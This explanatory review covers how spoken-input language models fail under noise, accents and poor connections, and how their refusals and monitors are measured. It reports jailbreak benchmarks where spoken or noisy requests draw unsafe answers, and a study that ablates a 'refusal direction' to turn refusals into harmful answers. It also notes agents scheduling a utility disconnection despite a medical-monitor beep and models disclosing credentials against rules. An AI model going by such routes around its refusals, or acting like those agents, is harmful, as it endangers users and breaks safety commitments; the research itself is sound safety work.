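# Audio Robustness Failures in Spoken-Input Language Models, and the Monitoring Built to Catch Them

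## How a spoken-input model turns sound into an answer

An audio-language model is a language model that receives sound directly, rather than only text. Voice assistants, telephone agents and live translation services run on such models. Audio robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as it should when the sound changes but the request stays the same. The sound might change because of a bad phone line, background noise, an accent that was rare in the training data, another person talking, or an attacker altering the recording. Developers also run monitors, which are separate components that check a model's input or output and can block, warn or report.

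Much of the subject goes back to a short paragraph in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), the safety report for a model that took in and produced speech with a single neural network. The card lists audio robustness among the risks whose safeguards were "nascent or still in development". OpenAI had seen "anecdotal evidence" that the model's safety behaviour weakened when the input was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, deliberately or accidentally, while it was speaking. The card gives no measurements of these effects, such as the noise level, the number of trials or how often refusals failed. Its figures on refusals come from synthetic speech (speech generated from text), and OpenAI warned that such tests might miss background noise, cross-talk and differences of intonation.

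The finding no longer describes the current product. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live to replace the existing ChatGPT voice, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-Live to Make ChatGPT Voice Feel Like a Real Conversation* (2026). OpenAI says the new models focus better amid distracting noise. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* reports that claim but gives no figure. But the conditions on OpenAI's list are ordinary, and researchers have since measured several of them on other models. Their results are much easier to understand with some knowledge of how a model turns sound into a reply.

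### From the microphone to the reply

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at a fixed rate. Each measurement is called a sample. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech models, a recording can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (half the sampling rate), which covers most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another. If the speech then travels over a network, the phone or browser usually compresses it by discarding detail that a human listener would hardly miss, and the receiving end rebuilds an approximation. Any damage at these stages affects every later component, and none of them can recover a consonant that the microphone never picked up, though they may be able to guess it from context.

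Next, the system has to detect whether someone is speaking and when they have finished. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2024, answered when it detected silence, and according to Engadget it often mistook a brief pause for the end of a question. Cutting a speaker off too early can change the request. If a user says "delete the file only if Sam agrees" and pauses after "file", the system can take it as an instruction to delete the file unconditionally. GPT-Live is a full-duplex model, which means it listens while it speaks. MacRumors reports that it decides several times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

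From here the steps depend on the model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes an open model from Alibaba that accepts text, images, sound and video. If a user speaks to it for ten seconds, the recording contains 160,000 numbers, at 16,000 samples a second. The system first turns these into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. It computes each column of the table from a 25-millisecond window (400 samples), moving the window forward by 10 milliseconds (160 samples) each time. Ten seconds therefore give about 1,000 columns, or frames, of 128 numbers each.

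Next, a network called the audio encoder turns the sound into the vectors that the language model reads. In Qwen3-Omni, the encoder's first layers shorten the sequence by a factor of eight, to 12.5 vectors a second. Each vector stands for about 80 milliseconds of sound, so the ten seconds become 125 vectors. The encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces 25 vectors a second, or 250 for the same recording. Alibaba's successor model, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), produces one every 160 milliseconds, or about 62 in all. At these rates, a decisive word can occupy very few vectors. If a speaker says "not" in a fifth of a second, the word takes up five vectors in HyperCLOVA, two or three in Qwen3-Omni and little more than one in Qwen3.5-Omni. A low rate does not by itself lose the word, because each vector is a long list of numbers and the encoder's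 later layers mix in information from the surrounding seconds.

What the encoder preserves depends on what its developers trained it to do. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Omni's encoder on 20 million hours of audio. Of that, 80% was Chinese and English speech with machine-generated transcripts, and 10% was speech recognition data in other languages. Only the remaining 10% was data for broader audio understanding.

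The vectors then go to the language model. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, divide the usual design into an encoder, a projector that fits the encoder's vectors to the format the language model uses for text, and the language model itself. Some designs instead replace the vectors with discrete audio tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of sounds. Luo and colleagues point out that compressing audio into tokens can discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors keep more of the sound and so give an attacker more to manipulate.

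At this stage, a model can also understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it. If a model has learned from written examples to refuse requests for help with a crime, that training carries over to speech only if the speech vectors affect the language model in the same way as the written words would. Noise or an unusual voice can shift the vectors, and nothing in the design guarantees that a model that still understands the request will still refuse it.

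The last step is the reply. In Qwen3-Omni, a part of the model called the Thinker writes text, and another called the Talker turns that text into speech as it arrives, 80 milliseconds at a time. The Talker also uses features of the original sound, so the reply's tone can fit the conversation. In theory, the system can output the first sound 234 milliseconds after the request. Separating the Thinker from the Talker also lets a safety filter inspect or replace the text before the Talker speaks it.

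### What a transcript keeps and what it drops

The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a text model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of the field, adds dialogue management and back-end services to these stages. The newer design reasons over audio inside one model. Both designs were on the market in 2026, and users may be unable to tell which kind they are talking to. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 to developers in May, and The Next Web (2026) described the release as a bet on the single-model design over "stitching three vendors together".

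The text model in a cascade receives the words and any punctuation the recogniser supplies, but not the tremor in a voice or a second person whispering instructions. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) measures this loss using calls in which the words stay fixed and the sound changes what an agent should do. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. On 150 calls where the cue lay in the delivery, the disfluency or the speaker, none of the added fillers or repetitions reached the transcript.

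*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) uses information theory to measure how much information about the correct answer is in the sound but missing from the transcript. Let A be the sound, T its transcript and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I(A;Y) is roughly how much knowing the sound tells you about the answer. The paper defines a task's "acoustic surplus" as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), which cannot be negative because the recogniser computes the transcript from the sound. The surplus is close to zero for a question about a capital city, because the words are enough, but it may be large for sarcasm. Billa hypothesises that where it is close to zero, an audio-language model and a cascade using the same text model should give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

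At least one spoken-input model behaves almost like a cascade, in which a speech recognizer transcribes the audio and a text model answers from the transcript. Billa built a cascade from Whisper and the text model inside Ultravox, an open audio-language model, then had the cascade and Ultravox sort spoken news items by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcription was correct, so the text model's reasoning was at fault. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matching cascade much less. Billa also found the literal words of the transcript emerging in both models' intermediate layers, and evidence that the models needed those words to answer.

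The extra information in sound helps only if the model uses it, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. *AzeroS* (2026), the paper on the audio-language model of the same name, found that cascades beat most audio-language models at answering spoken questions but trailed them on tests of emotion, tone and speaking style. Billa found the opposite for emotions in television dialogue, where the three open audio-language models scored between 30% and 44% and a cascade, which reads only the words, scored 52%. Noise also hurt the cascade less. With babble as loud as the speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points on judging sentiment and the cascade lost 2.6. Billa's models are at least a generation old, so these results may not apply to current products.

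Mangla's figures, from September 2026, are current and still show poor performance. Of the 23 audio systems that could also run on a written transcript, only 11 changed their actions in response to the sound by more than a words-only cascade did. In one call, a customer agrees to have a utility disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems could identify the beeping when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold that the rules require. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would have raised the leading systems' score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and perfect decisions by 0.28. The preprint has a single author, and most of its speech is synthetic. An automated judge admitted most of the scored clips without a human rating, and its ratings matched people's on only a third of the 61 clips where the two could be compared.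 I would trust the direction of the results more than the exact figures if it were less consistent, but all 28 systems tested erred by favouring the words over the sound.

In a cascade, a monitor can read the same transcript as the text model. An audio-language model produces no transcript of its input, so a transcript monitor, such as the one OpenAI ran on GPT-4o's conversations, needs its own speech recogniser, which may make different mistakes from the model.

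### Two kinds of failure and how to count them

A model can misunderstand the speaker, or it can understand a request it should refuse and answer it anyway. The second failure is a loss of safety robustness, which is the degree to which a model keeps refusing such requests when only the sound changes. The two failures need separate measurements because one can become more common as the other becomes less common. If noise makes a dangerous question unintelligible to the model, it gives no dangerous answer, and a test that only counts dangerous answers would record that as good safety.

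For misunderstanding, the standard measure is word error rate. Line up the recogniser's transcript with what the person said, count the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words as errors. Researchers usually report it against the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels. At 0 decibels the two are equally powerful, and at 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise.

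The formula gives every word the same weight, although some words matter more to people than others. Suppose someone says "do not book the flight to Boston" and the recogniser writes "do book the flight to Austin". It has deleted one word and substituted another, which is two errors in seven words, or 29%. Losing "not" reversed the request, and the wrong city would have spoiled the booking even if the customer had wanted one. Dropping two "ums" from a seven-word sentence would do no harm, but it would also score 29%.

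This also happens in realistic conditions. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated doctor-patient consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and had a fixed text model write the medical notes. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, meaning those a language model judged clinically risky when compared with a physician-checked reference. This sense of "unsafe" is unrelated to refusals. In one example, a patient says he does not see a larger circular rash, but the negation is lost and the rash enters the record. In another, two hours of intense pain become two days.

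Some researchers therefore score meaning as well as words. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) gives the example of "it is lovely" transcribed as "it is not", which has a word error rate of 0.33 and a semantic error of 0.67. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each transcript preserves the speaker's meaning, and reports the share that do not. Mistakes by the judge make such scores less accurate. Any transcript-based score is also an indirect measure of an audio-language model, because a tester has to ask the model for a transcript, which is a different task from answering.

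Safety robustness is measured by the change in attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that draw an unsafe answer. If a model gives unsafe answers to 4 of 100 harmful requests in a quiet recording and to 15 of the same 100 with traffic noise in the background, its attack success rate has risen from 4% to 15%, and the 11-point rise is the loss of safety robustness. The comparison only works if the requests are the same in both conditions. An evaluation also needs the benign refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

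Monitors are judged by their precision, the share of alarms that are right, and their recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm. OpenAI reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English for the classifier that checked whether GPT-4o kept to its permitted voices. Both figures are needed, and precision depends heavily on how rare the real cases are. If 20 of 10,000 spoken requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless requests, it raises about 118 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is about 15%.

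## Whether refusals learned from text hold for clear speech

Before adding noise to a recording, a tester needs to know how the model handles the same request when it is typed and when it is spoken clearly. If the model refuses the typed request but answers the clearly spoken one, noise is not the cause. The comparison also shows how far developers can rely on their existing safety training, most of which uses text, for spoken requests.

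Refusals learned from text could carry over to speech because typed and spoken requests are processed by the same language model. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models are usually trained, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni as an example. Developers first train the audio encoder and projector while keeping the language model fixed, so the encoder has to produce vectors that the language model can already use. Then they train all the parts together. If this worked perfectly, a spoken request would produce the same internal state as its typed version, and a model that refused the typed request would also refuse the spoken one.

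Chen and colleagues also work out how close the two have to be. Take a set of requests and compare the internal states they produce when typed with those they produce when spoken. Let δ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. Then:

difference in the share of unsafe answers ≤ √(δ/2)

If δ is 0.02, the shares can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If δ is 2, the formula allows a difference of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The researchers' estimates for real models can fall below 2, but a value just below 2 would still allow a very large gap. The formula also applies to failures, so a model that represents speech exactly as it represents text will answer the same harmful requests when they are spoken as when they are written.

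Refusals learned from text could still fail to carry over to speech, because a model can learn to answer spoken questions well without learning to refuse the ones it should. Training the parts together also changes the language model, which could weaken its refusals.

### What a spoken refusal depends on

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested which part of a model makes it lean towards refusing. They took 588 harmful requests from standard text benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. A request to write malware, for example, might be paired with a question about how security teams contain it. They converted all the requests to speech with a synthesiser. At several layers of the language model, they averaged the internal states for the harmful requests and for the harmless ones, then subtracted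 one average from the other to get a direction along which the two kinds of request differ. They then removed the component along this direction from the model's state while it processed harmful requests from categories they had not used to compute the direction, and checked whether the model still leaned towards refusing.

They measured the lean from the first word of the reply, using the probabilities of words that usually open a refusal ("I'm", "Unfortunately") and words that usually open a helpful answer ("Sure", "Here"):

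G = log (probability of refusal openers / probability of compliance openers)

In Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 before the intervention, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of refusing. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered G to −0.25, slightly worse than even odds. Removing the equivalent direction at the projector, where speech enters the language model, changed G by only 0.013. The largest effects in the other four models were also in the middle and later layers of the language model.

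The same refusal direction largely works for text and speech. When Foo and Lee computed it from typed requests and removed it during spoken ones, the effect was 99% as large as with the direction computed from speech. In the reverse test, the direction computed from speech had 73% of the text direction's effect on typed requests. So Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken refusals seem to depend mostly on what the text model had already learned. The model may form something like an internal transcript, which would fit Billa's finding that the literal words emerge in the intermediate layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio.

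Some of the effect comes from phrasing, though, because only the harmless requests came from templates. When Foo and Lee used naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, which is still far larger than the effect at layer 8. The first word is also a poor predictor of the rest of the answer in some models. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's, another open model.

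A speech model built on a text model that refuses harmful requests does not always refuse them when they are spoken. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful spoken request in the baseline test, while Audio Flamingo 3, which uses the same text model, refused 68%. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, both built on Llama 3.1, refused 83% and 87%. LLaMA-Omni, also built on Llama 3.1, refused so few that Foo and Lee left it out of the main analysis. Since the text models are roughly the same within each group, the differences most likely come from how the developers added speech and what they trained afterwards.

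### The same requests, typed and spoken

In 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's refusals in text and speech. It converted its existing text safety tests to synthetic speech, played them to the model and scored transcripts of the spoken answers. The results are now out of date, but later tests followed the same approach.

| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Text | Audio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
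| Not over-refuse | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The top row means that 5% of answers to typed requests were unsafe, compared with 7% for spoken ones. In the bottom row, the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests, was about equally common in both forms. OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred strongly from text to audio. The table does not include the number of requests, which matters for a gap this small. A two-point difference could easily be chance with 200 requests in each form, but would be hard to dismiss as chance with 5,000.

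Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison for *JALMBench*, a benchmark published at the ICLR conference in 2026. They collected 246 harmful requests from four text benchmarks and had Google's speech synthesiser read them in a neutral American voice. They gave the written and spoken versions to 12 models, most of them released between 2023 and early 2025. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. On a sample of 180 answers, its verdicts matched those of human annotators almost perfectly.

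The average attack success rate was 17.0% for typed requests and 21.5% for spoken ones, but the individual models differ so much that the averages are not very informative:

| Model | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 |
| DiVA | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 |
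| VITA-1.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 |
| SALMONN | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |

LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the whole rise. Without them, the average is lower for speech (15.8%) than for text (18.2%). This doesn't mean speech is safer, because Peng and colleagues attribute the falls in SpeechGPT and Spirit LM to poor performance on audio. In the other eight models, the rate rose by 0.4 to 3.2 points, or one to eight requests out of 246. GPT-4o-Audio, for instance, went from two unsafe answers to eight.

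Those eight small rises are all in the same direction, which suggests that speech slightly weakens refusals even in models where they mostly carry over from text. But the measurements are rough. Another table in the same paper lists a different spoken rate for GLM-4-Voice, 26.4%, on what appears to be the same test. Freeze-Omni accepts text only in its system prompt, which is normally reserved for a developer's instructions, so the researchers had to put the typed requests there.

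Peng and colleagues plotted the final-layer states of three models in two dimensions to see why some models stopped refusing harmful requests when they were spoken. In LLaMA-Omni, typed harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, but spoken ones formed a single cluster. In Qwen2-Audio, spoken harmful and harmless requests stayed separate, and in GLM-4-Voice the text and speech clusters overlapped. The plots fit the refusal rates but do not establish the cause. In Foo and Lee's test, harmful and harmless speech were almost perfectly separable at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, yet removing the difference at that layer hardly affected refusals.

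Peng and colleagues interpret these results as favouring models that turn sound into discrete tokens and train on interleaved speech and text, as GLM-4-Voice does. Their table only weakly supports the use of tokens, because Qwen2-Audio uses continuous vectors and had an even smaller gap than GLM-4-Voice, and the two models with the largest falls both use tokens.

### Newer models and an exception

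Newer models are better at refusing plainly harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o-Audio, Qwen3-Omni and two other open models in English and Chinese, counting a redirection to safe help as a refusal. Every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of plainly harmful requests, and their refusal rates dropped little from text to speech. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests when typed and 92.1% when spoken clearly.

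The exception was a set of 800 test items in which a user gives the model a credential, such as an account number or an access key, and asks it to repeat, format, check or save it. Under the benchmark's rules, the model should withhold the credential. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it in 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 68.5% and 89.8%. The open models disclosed it in 67% to 82% of typed requests, so their protection was already weak before the switch to speech.

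On clear English speech, Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the credential items as sensitive when asked but still disclosed 88.8% of them, so mishearing does not explain the disclosures. Whether an assistant should refuse to read a user's own account number back to them is debatable, but the same rule applied to typed requests. Good transfer of one kind of refusal from text to speech is therefore not evidence that another kind will transfer.

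Other tests confirm that results depend heavily on the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text, though the differences were modest. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) played 100 harmful requests to ten open models and got unsafe answers to 7.1% on average. They tested only audio, so this figure does not show how audio compares with text. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), the average for spoken requests in a single language was 16.39%, and Voxtral's rate reached 46.80%. Foo and Lee also found Voxtral weak, with a refusal rate of 60%.

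### What synthetic speech leaves out

Nearly all these figures come from synthetic speech, which lacks the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use. OpenAI listed other drawbacks in the GPT-4o card. The synthesiser can make mistakes that a tester may then blame on the model. It also handles equations, code and text poorly when they rely on visual layout, so OpenAI left such material out or rewrote it.

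Using a synthetic voice instead of a human one seems to make little difference. Peng and colleagues had six people record some of the JALMBench requests. The average attack success rate was 21.5% for the human voices and 22.1% for the synthetic voice. The two rates differed by 2.2 points or less for 11 of the 12 models, and by about five points for SALMONN. Wang and colleagues replaced synthetic speech with human recordings in four other tests, where the right response depends on cues such as emotion or a child in the background, and average scores changed by about three points.

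The choice of voice can still change the result. Qwen2-Audio's rate of unsafe answers was 7.3% with the default synthetic voice, almost the same as for text, but 15.4% with either a male or a female American voice from the same test. Depending on the voice, a tester using only one could have reported either near-perfect transfer or a doubling of unsafe answers. Gaps of two or three points measured with a single voice therefore deserve little weight. LLaMA-Omni's 49-point gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of voice, and its rate stayed between 56% and 68% in every English voice tested, including those with accents.

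Recordings of people reading from a script don't capture how people make requests aloud, when they hesitate, correct themselves and choose words they would not write. Foo and Lee tested the effect of wording by rewriting 47 spoken requests to share few words with the originals. Removing the refusal direction still had 75% of its earlier effect, but a synthesiser read those versions too. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip on which Whisper's word error rate exceeded 5%, which makes their comparison fairer but removes some of the speech most likely to cause trouble.

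Scoring only a transcript of the answer also misses everything in the audio besides the words. OpenAI pointed out that generated audio can contain background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice. If a model declined a request in words while imitating the user's voice, the test would record a correct refusal. OpenAI used a separate classifier to check the voice, but the 0.93 in its table covers only what the model said.

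## Background noise, reverberation and poor connections

Clean recordings are the easiest speech for a model to process, but people also talk to voice assistants from across a kitchen, in moving cars and over weak phone connections. Each of these conditions changes the sound in a different way before it reaches the model.

### How each problem changes the sound

Background noise adds its own energy to the speech. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

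signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) = 10 log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

Power grows with the square of amplitude. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1 and the noise 0.01, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. If the noise rises to 0.05, the speech has only four times its power, and the ratio falls to 6 decibels.

Two testers can get different signal-to-noise ratios from the same recording, depending on whether they include the pauses in speech. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a test of speech recognisers in simulated rooms, counts only the moments when the person is speaking. If someone speaks for half of a recording, averaging over the whole recording halves the speech power and lowers the ratio by 3 decibels.

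On a spectrogram, noise fills in the quiet areas. Vowels are loud enough to stand out from moderate noise, but weak consonants such as "f" and "th" can disappear, so "thin" and "fin" start to look alike.

Reverberation is sound that bounces off walls and furniture and reaches the microphone late. The usual measure is RT60, the time the reflected sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. In a room with an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, a vowel takes about 0.27 seconds to fade by 20 decibels. At Qwen3-Omni's rates, that is 27 columns of the spectrogram and more than three of the encoder's vectors, so a loud vowel can cover the quieter consonant after it. The problem gets worse as the speaker moves away from the microphone, because the direct sound weakens while the reflections stay almost as strong. The signal-to-noise ratio may not show any of this, because some researchers, such as Saini and colleagues,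 count reflections of the speech as speech.

A traditional phone call carries 8,000 samples a second, so it contains nothing above 4,000 hertz. According to Saini and colleagues, most consonant energy lies between 2,000 and 8,000 hertz, so a call removes a good part of it. Converting the call to 16,000 samples a second gives the encoder the format it needs but leaves the upper bands of the spectrogram empty. Compression also distorts some of the remaining audio.

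When a sound is too loud for the recording equipment, the equipment clips it, flattening the peaks of the waveform and adding energy at frequencies the speaker never produced. Lost packets remove sound at every frequency, leaving gaps. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking an assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. Noise might turn "fifteen" into "fifty", while a gap at that word would remove the number altogether, and the assistant could only guess or ask.

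The audio encoder does not filter out this damage in its first layer. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the type of damage in a recording with 98% accuracy from the first layer of a recogniser's encoder, while text became readable only in the final stage. The layers in between have to separate the words from the recording conditions.

### How much models still understand

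Recent audio-language models perform well in moderate noise but poorly in heavy noise. *TELEVAL* (2025) tested 11 models on spoken questions in Chinese, with babble (many voices at once) mixed in at several levels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models and the average for all 11.

| Model | No added noise | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
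| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | 79.3 | 77.3 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.0 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 65.3 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 58.7 | 58.0 | 54.7 | 48.3 | 27.7 |
| Freeze-Omni | 57.7 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 9.0 |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 36.3 | 36.3 | 25.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 53.1 | 44.7 | 21.8 |

At 10 decibels the average fell by less than two points. At −5 decibels, where the babble has about three times the power of the speech, the models answered just over a third as many questions correctly as they did without babble. White noise, a steady hiss, had a similar effect at 0 decibels, with an average of 42.2%. A model's score in quiet conditions only roughly predicts its score in noise. Freeze-Omni and Qwen2.5-Omni scored a point apart without babble and 15 points apart at 0 decibels.

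The same kind of noise lowered scores much less in another Chinese test, *VocalBench-zh* (2025). With background noise at −5 decibels, Kimi-Audio kept 96% of its clean score and MiMo-Audio-Instruct kept 92%, compared with 37% and 51% in *TELEVAL*'s babble at that level. The questions probably explain much of the gap. *VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the English version of the test, drew its noisy items from open-ended requests for advice or explanations, and a language model graded the replies. A model that misses half of a question about sleeping better can still give useful advice, but missing one name may be enough to get a factual question wrong.

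GPT-4o-Audio did well in *AudioJudge* (2025), which used it to compare spoken answers. With white noise at 1 decibel, 73% to 93% of its verdicts stayed the same, depending on the verdict. This may be because a judge that misses a few words of a long answer still has enough information to compare it with another.

*VocalBench-zh* also simulated 70% packet loss, and the four models in this comparison kept between 87% and 97% of their clean scores.

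Scattered losses of very short pieces of audio would leave part of most words intact, but a single gap of a fifth of a second can remove a crucial word.

Tests of transcription cover more kinds of damage. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, ran seven systems on recordings of real people, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o Transcribe and Whisper Large V3. They altered each recording in one way at a time. These are the average word error rates for English:

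| Change to the recording | Read speech (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.1 | 19.9 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 31.9 |
| Distant microphone | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Landline compression (G.711) | 10.4 | 20.5 |
| Older mobile compression (GSM) | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| Short bursts of noise between words | 6.7 | 87.6 |

People transcribing samples from the benchmark got only 4.7% of the words wrong, so most of the speech was still intelligible. Which problems cause the most errors also depends on the type of speech. Landline compression more than doubled the error rate for read speech but hardly affected it for conversation. Average error rates are also an incomplete measure, because as reverberation increased, Qwen2-Audio's errors rose faster on the worst tenth of recordings than on average.

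Saini and colleagues found an even steeper decline in accuracy across a room. The error rates of the 15 leading recognisers they tested averaged 4.4% close to the microphone, 10.1% in rooms at 14 decibels or more, and 41.3% at 6 decibels or less. The best and worst recognisers were less than two points apart near the microphone, but ranged from 28.4% to 57.0% in the noisiest rooms. Most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, whose simulator produced the rooms, but they checked it against measurements in a real office, and the error rates differed by only 1.7 points on average.

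Larger models aren't always more robust, especially outside the major languages. In *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), a recogniser built for Amharic with at most 600 million parameters had an error rate of 42.7% on speech with room noise. General-purpose models of up to 7 billion parameters had error rates between 64.2% and 89.7%.

A model can score poorly on noisy speech for reasons other than the noise. *AHELM* (2025) reports word error rates on a robustness test that range from 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82.2% for an October 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio, with cascades taking three of the top five places. A model that tends to answer a speaker instead of transcribing them would do badly on such a test even without noise. Ivry and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same system on the same task with and without the added noise. They cite one such comparison, on requests that required software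 tools, in which noise made only a modest difference.

### Words that nobody said

Some recognisers produce words that nobody said when the sound is unclear. A recogniser such as Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already written. If the sound is unclear, it may continue with whatever usually follows those words. In one example from *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, a speaker says that things about birds "still look like a dinosaur", but the transcript refers to "other things about her". The transcript is fluent, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

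*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, drew attention to invented text and linked it to long stretches without speech. To test that link, Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of noise into each recording, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, so no recording gained more than two seconds of noise. Character error rates for conversation rose from 19.7% to 138.7% in Japanese and from 19.5% to 140.5% in Korean. Rates that high mean the systems added a lot of text. But the rate for Chinese conversation rose only from 14.6% to 24.9%, and read speech was affected much less in every language. Noise between words is therefore not enough by itself to produce invented text on this scale.

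Small recognisers are particularly prone to inserting words that were not spoken. In Saini and colleagues' noisiest rooms, Whisper's "base" model had a word error rate of 117% and "tiny" had one of 137%, although both score below 10% on clean speech. The models' transcripts contained repeated phrases and whole sentences that nobody had said.

A connection that cuts out mid-sentence can have a similar effect, because recognisers learn mostly from complete sentences and may invent an ending for an incomplete one. When Tay and colleagues cut English recordings short, between 6% and 12% of the transcripts contained invented content, depending on the system. For utterances of fewer than six words, the range was 21% to 39%. Tay and colleagues use the difference between "delete" and "delete all" to show what a wrong guess could do.

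A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a more robust recogniser, or by using a speech detector to remove long silences before transcription. The detector may not remove noise between words that lasts a fraction of a second. Tay and colleagues suggest that recognisers withhold a transcript when their confidence is low, but leave building and testing such a system to future work.

### Whether noise weakens refusals

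OpenAI warned that noise might make GPT-4o answer requests it should refuse. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine models in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, most of them now at least two generations old. They used Google's speech synthesiser to read out harmful requests, then added noise or changed the recordings in other ways without tuning the changes to any model. They counted an attack as successful if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answer harmful and the answer was longer than 50 words. The table shows the results for explicitly harmful requests, with changes in percentage points. They tested GPT-4o-Audio on a smaller set of requests because of the cost.

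| Model | Attack success without noise (%) | Crowd noise | Machine noise | White noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3 | +27.6 | +28.6 | +22.3 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4 | +16.1 | +20.3 | +7.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | +4.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | +1.9 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| BLSP | 47.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6 | −1.6 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
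| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | −6.5 | −5.5 | −0.4 |
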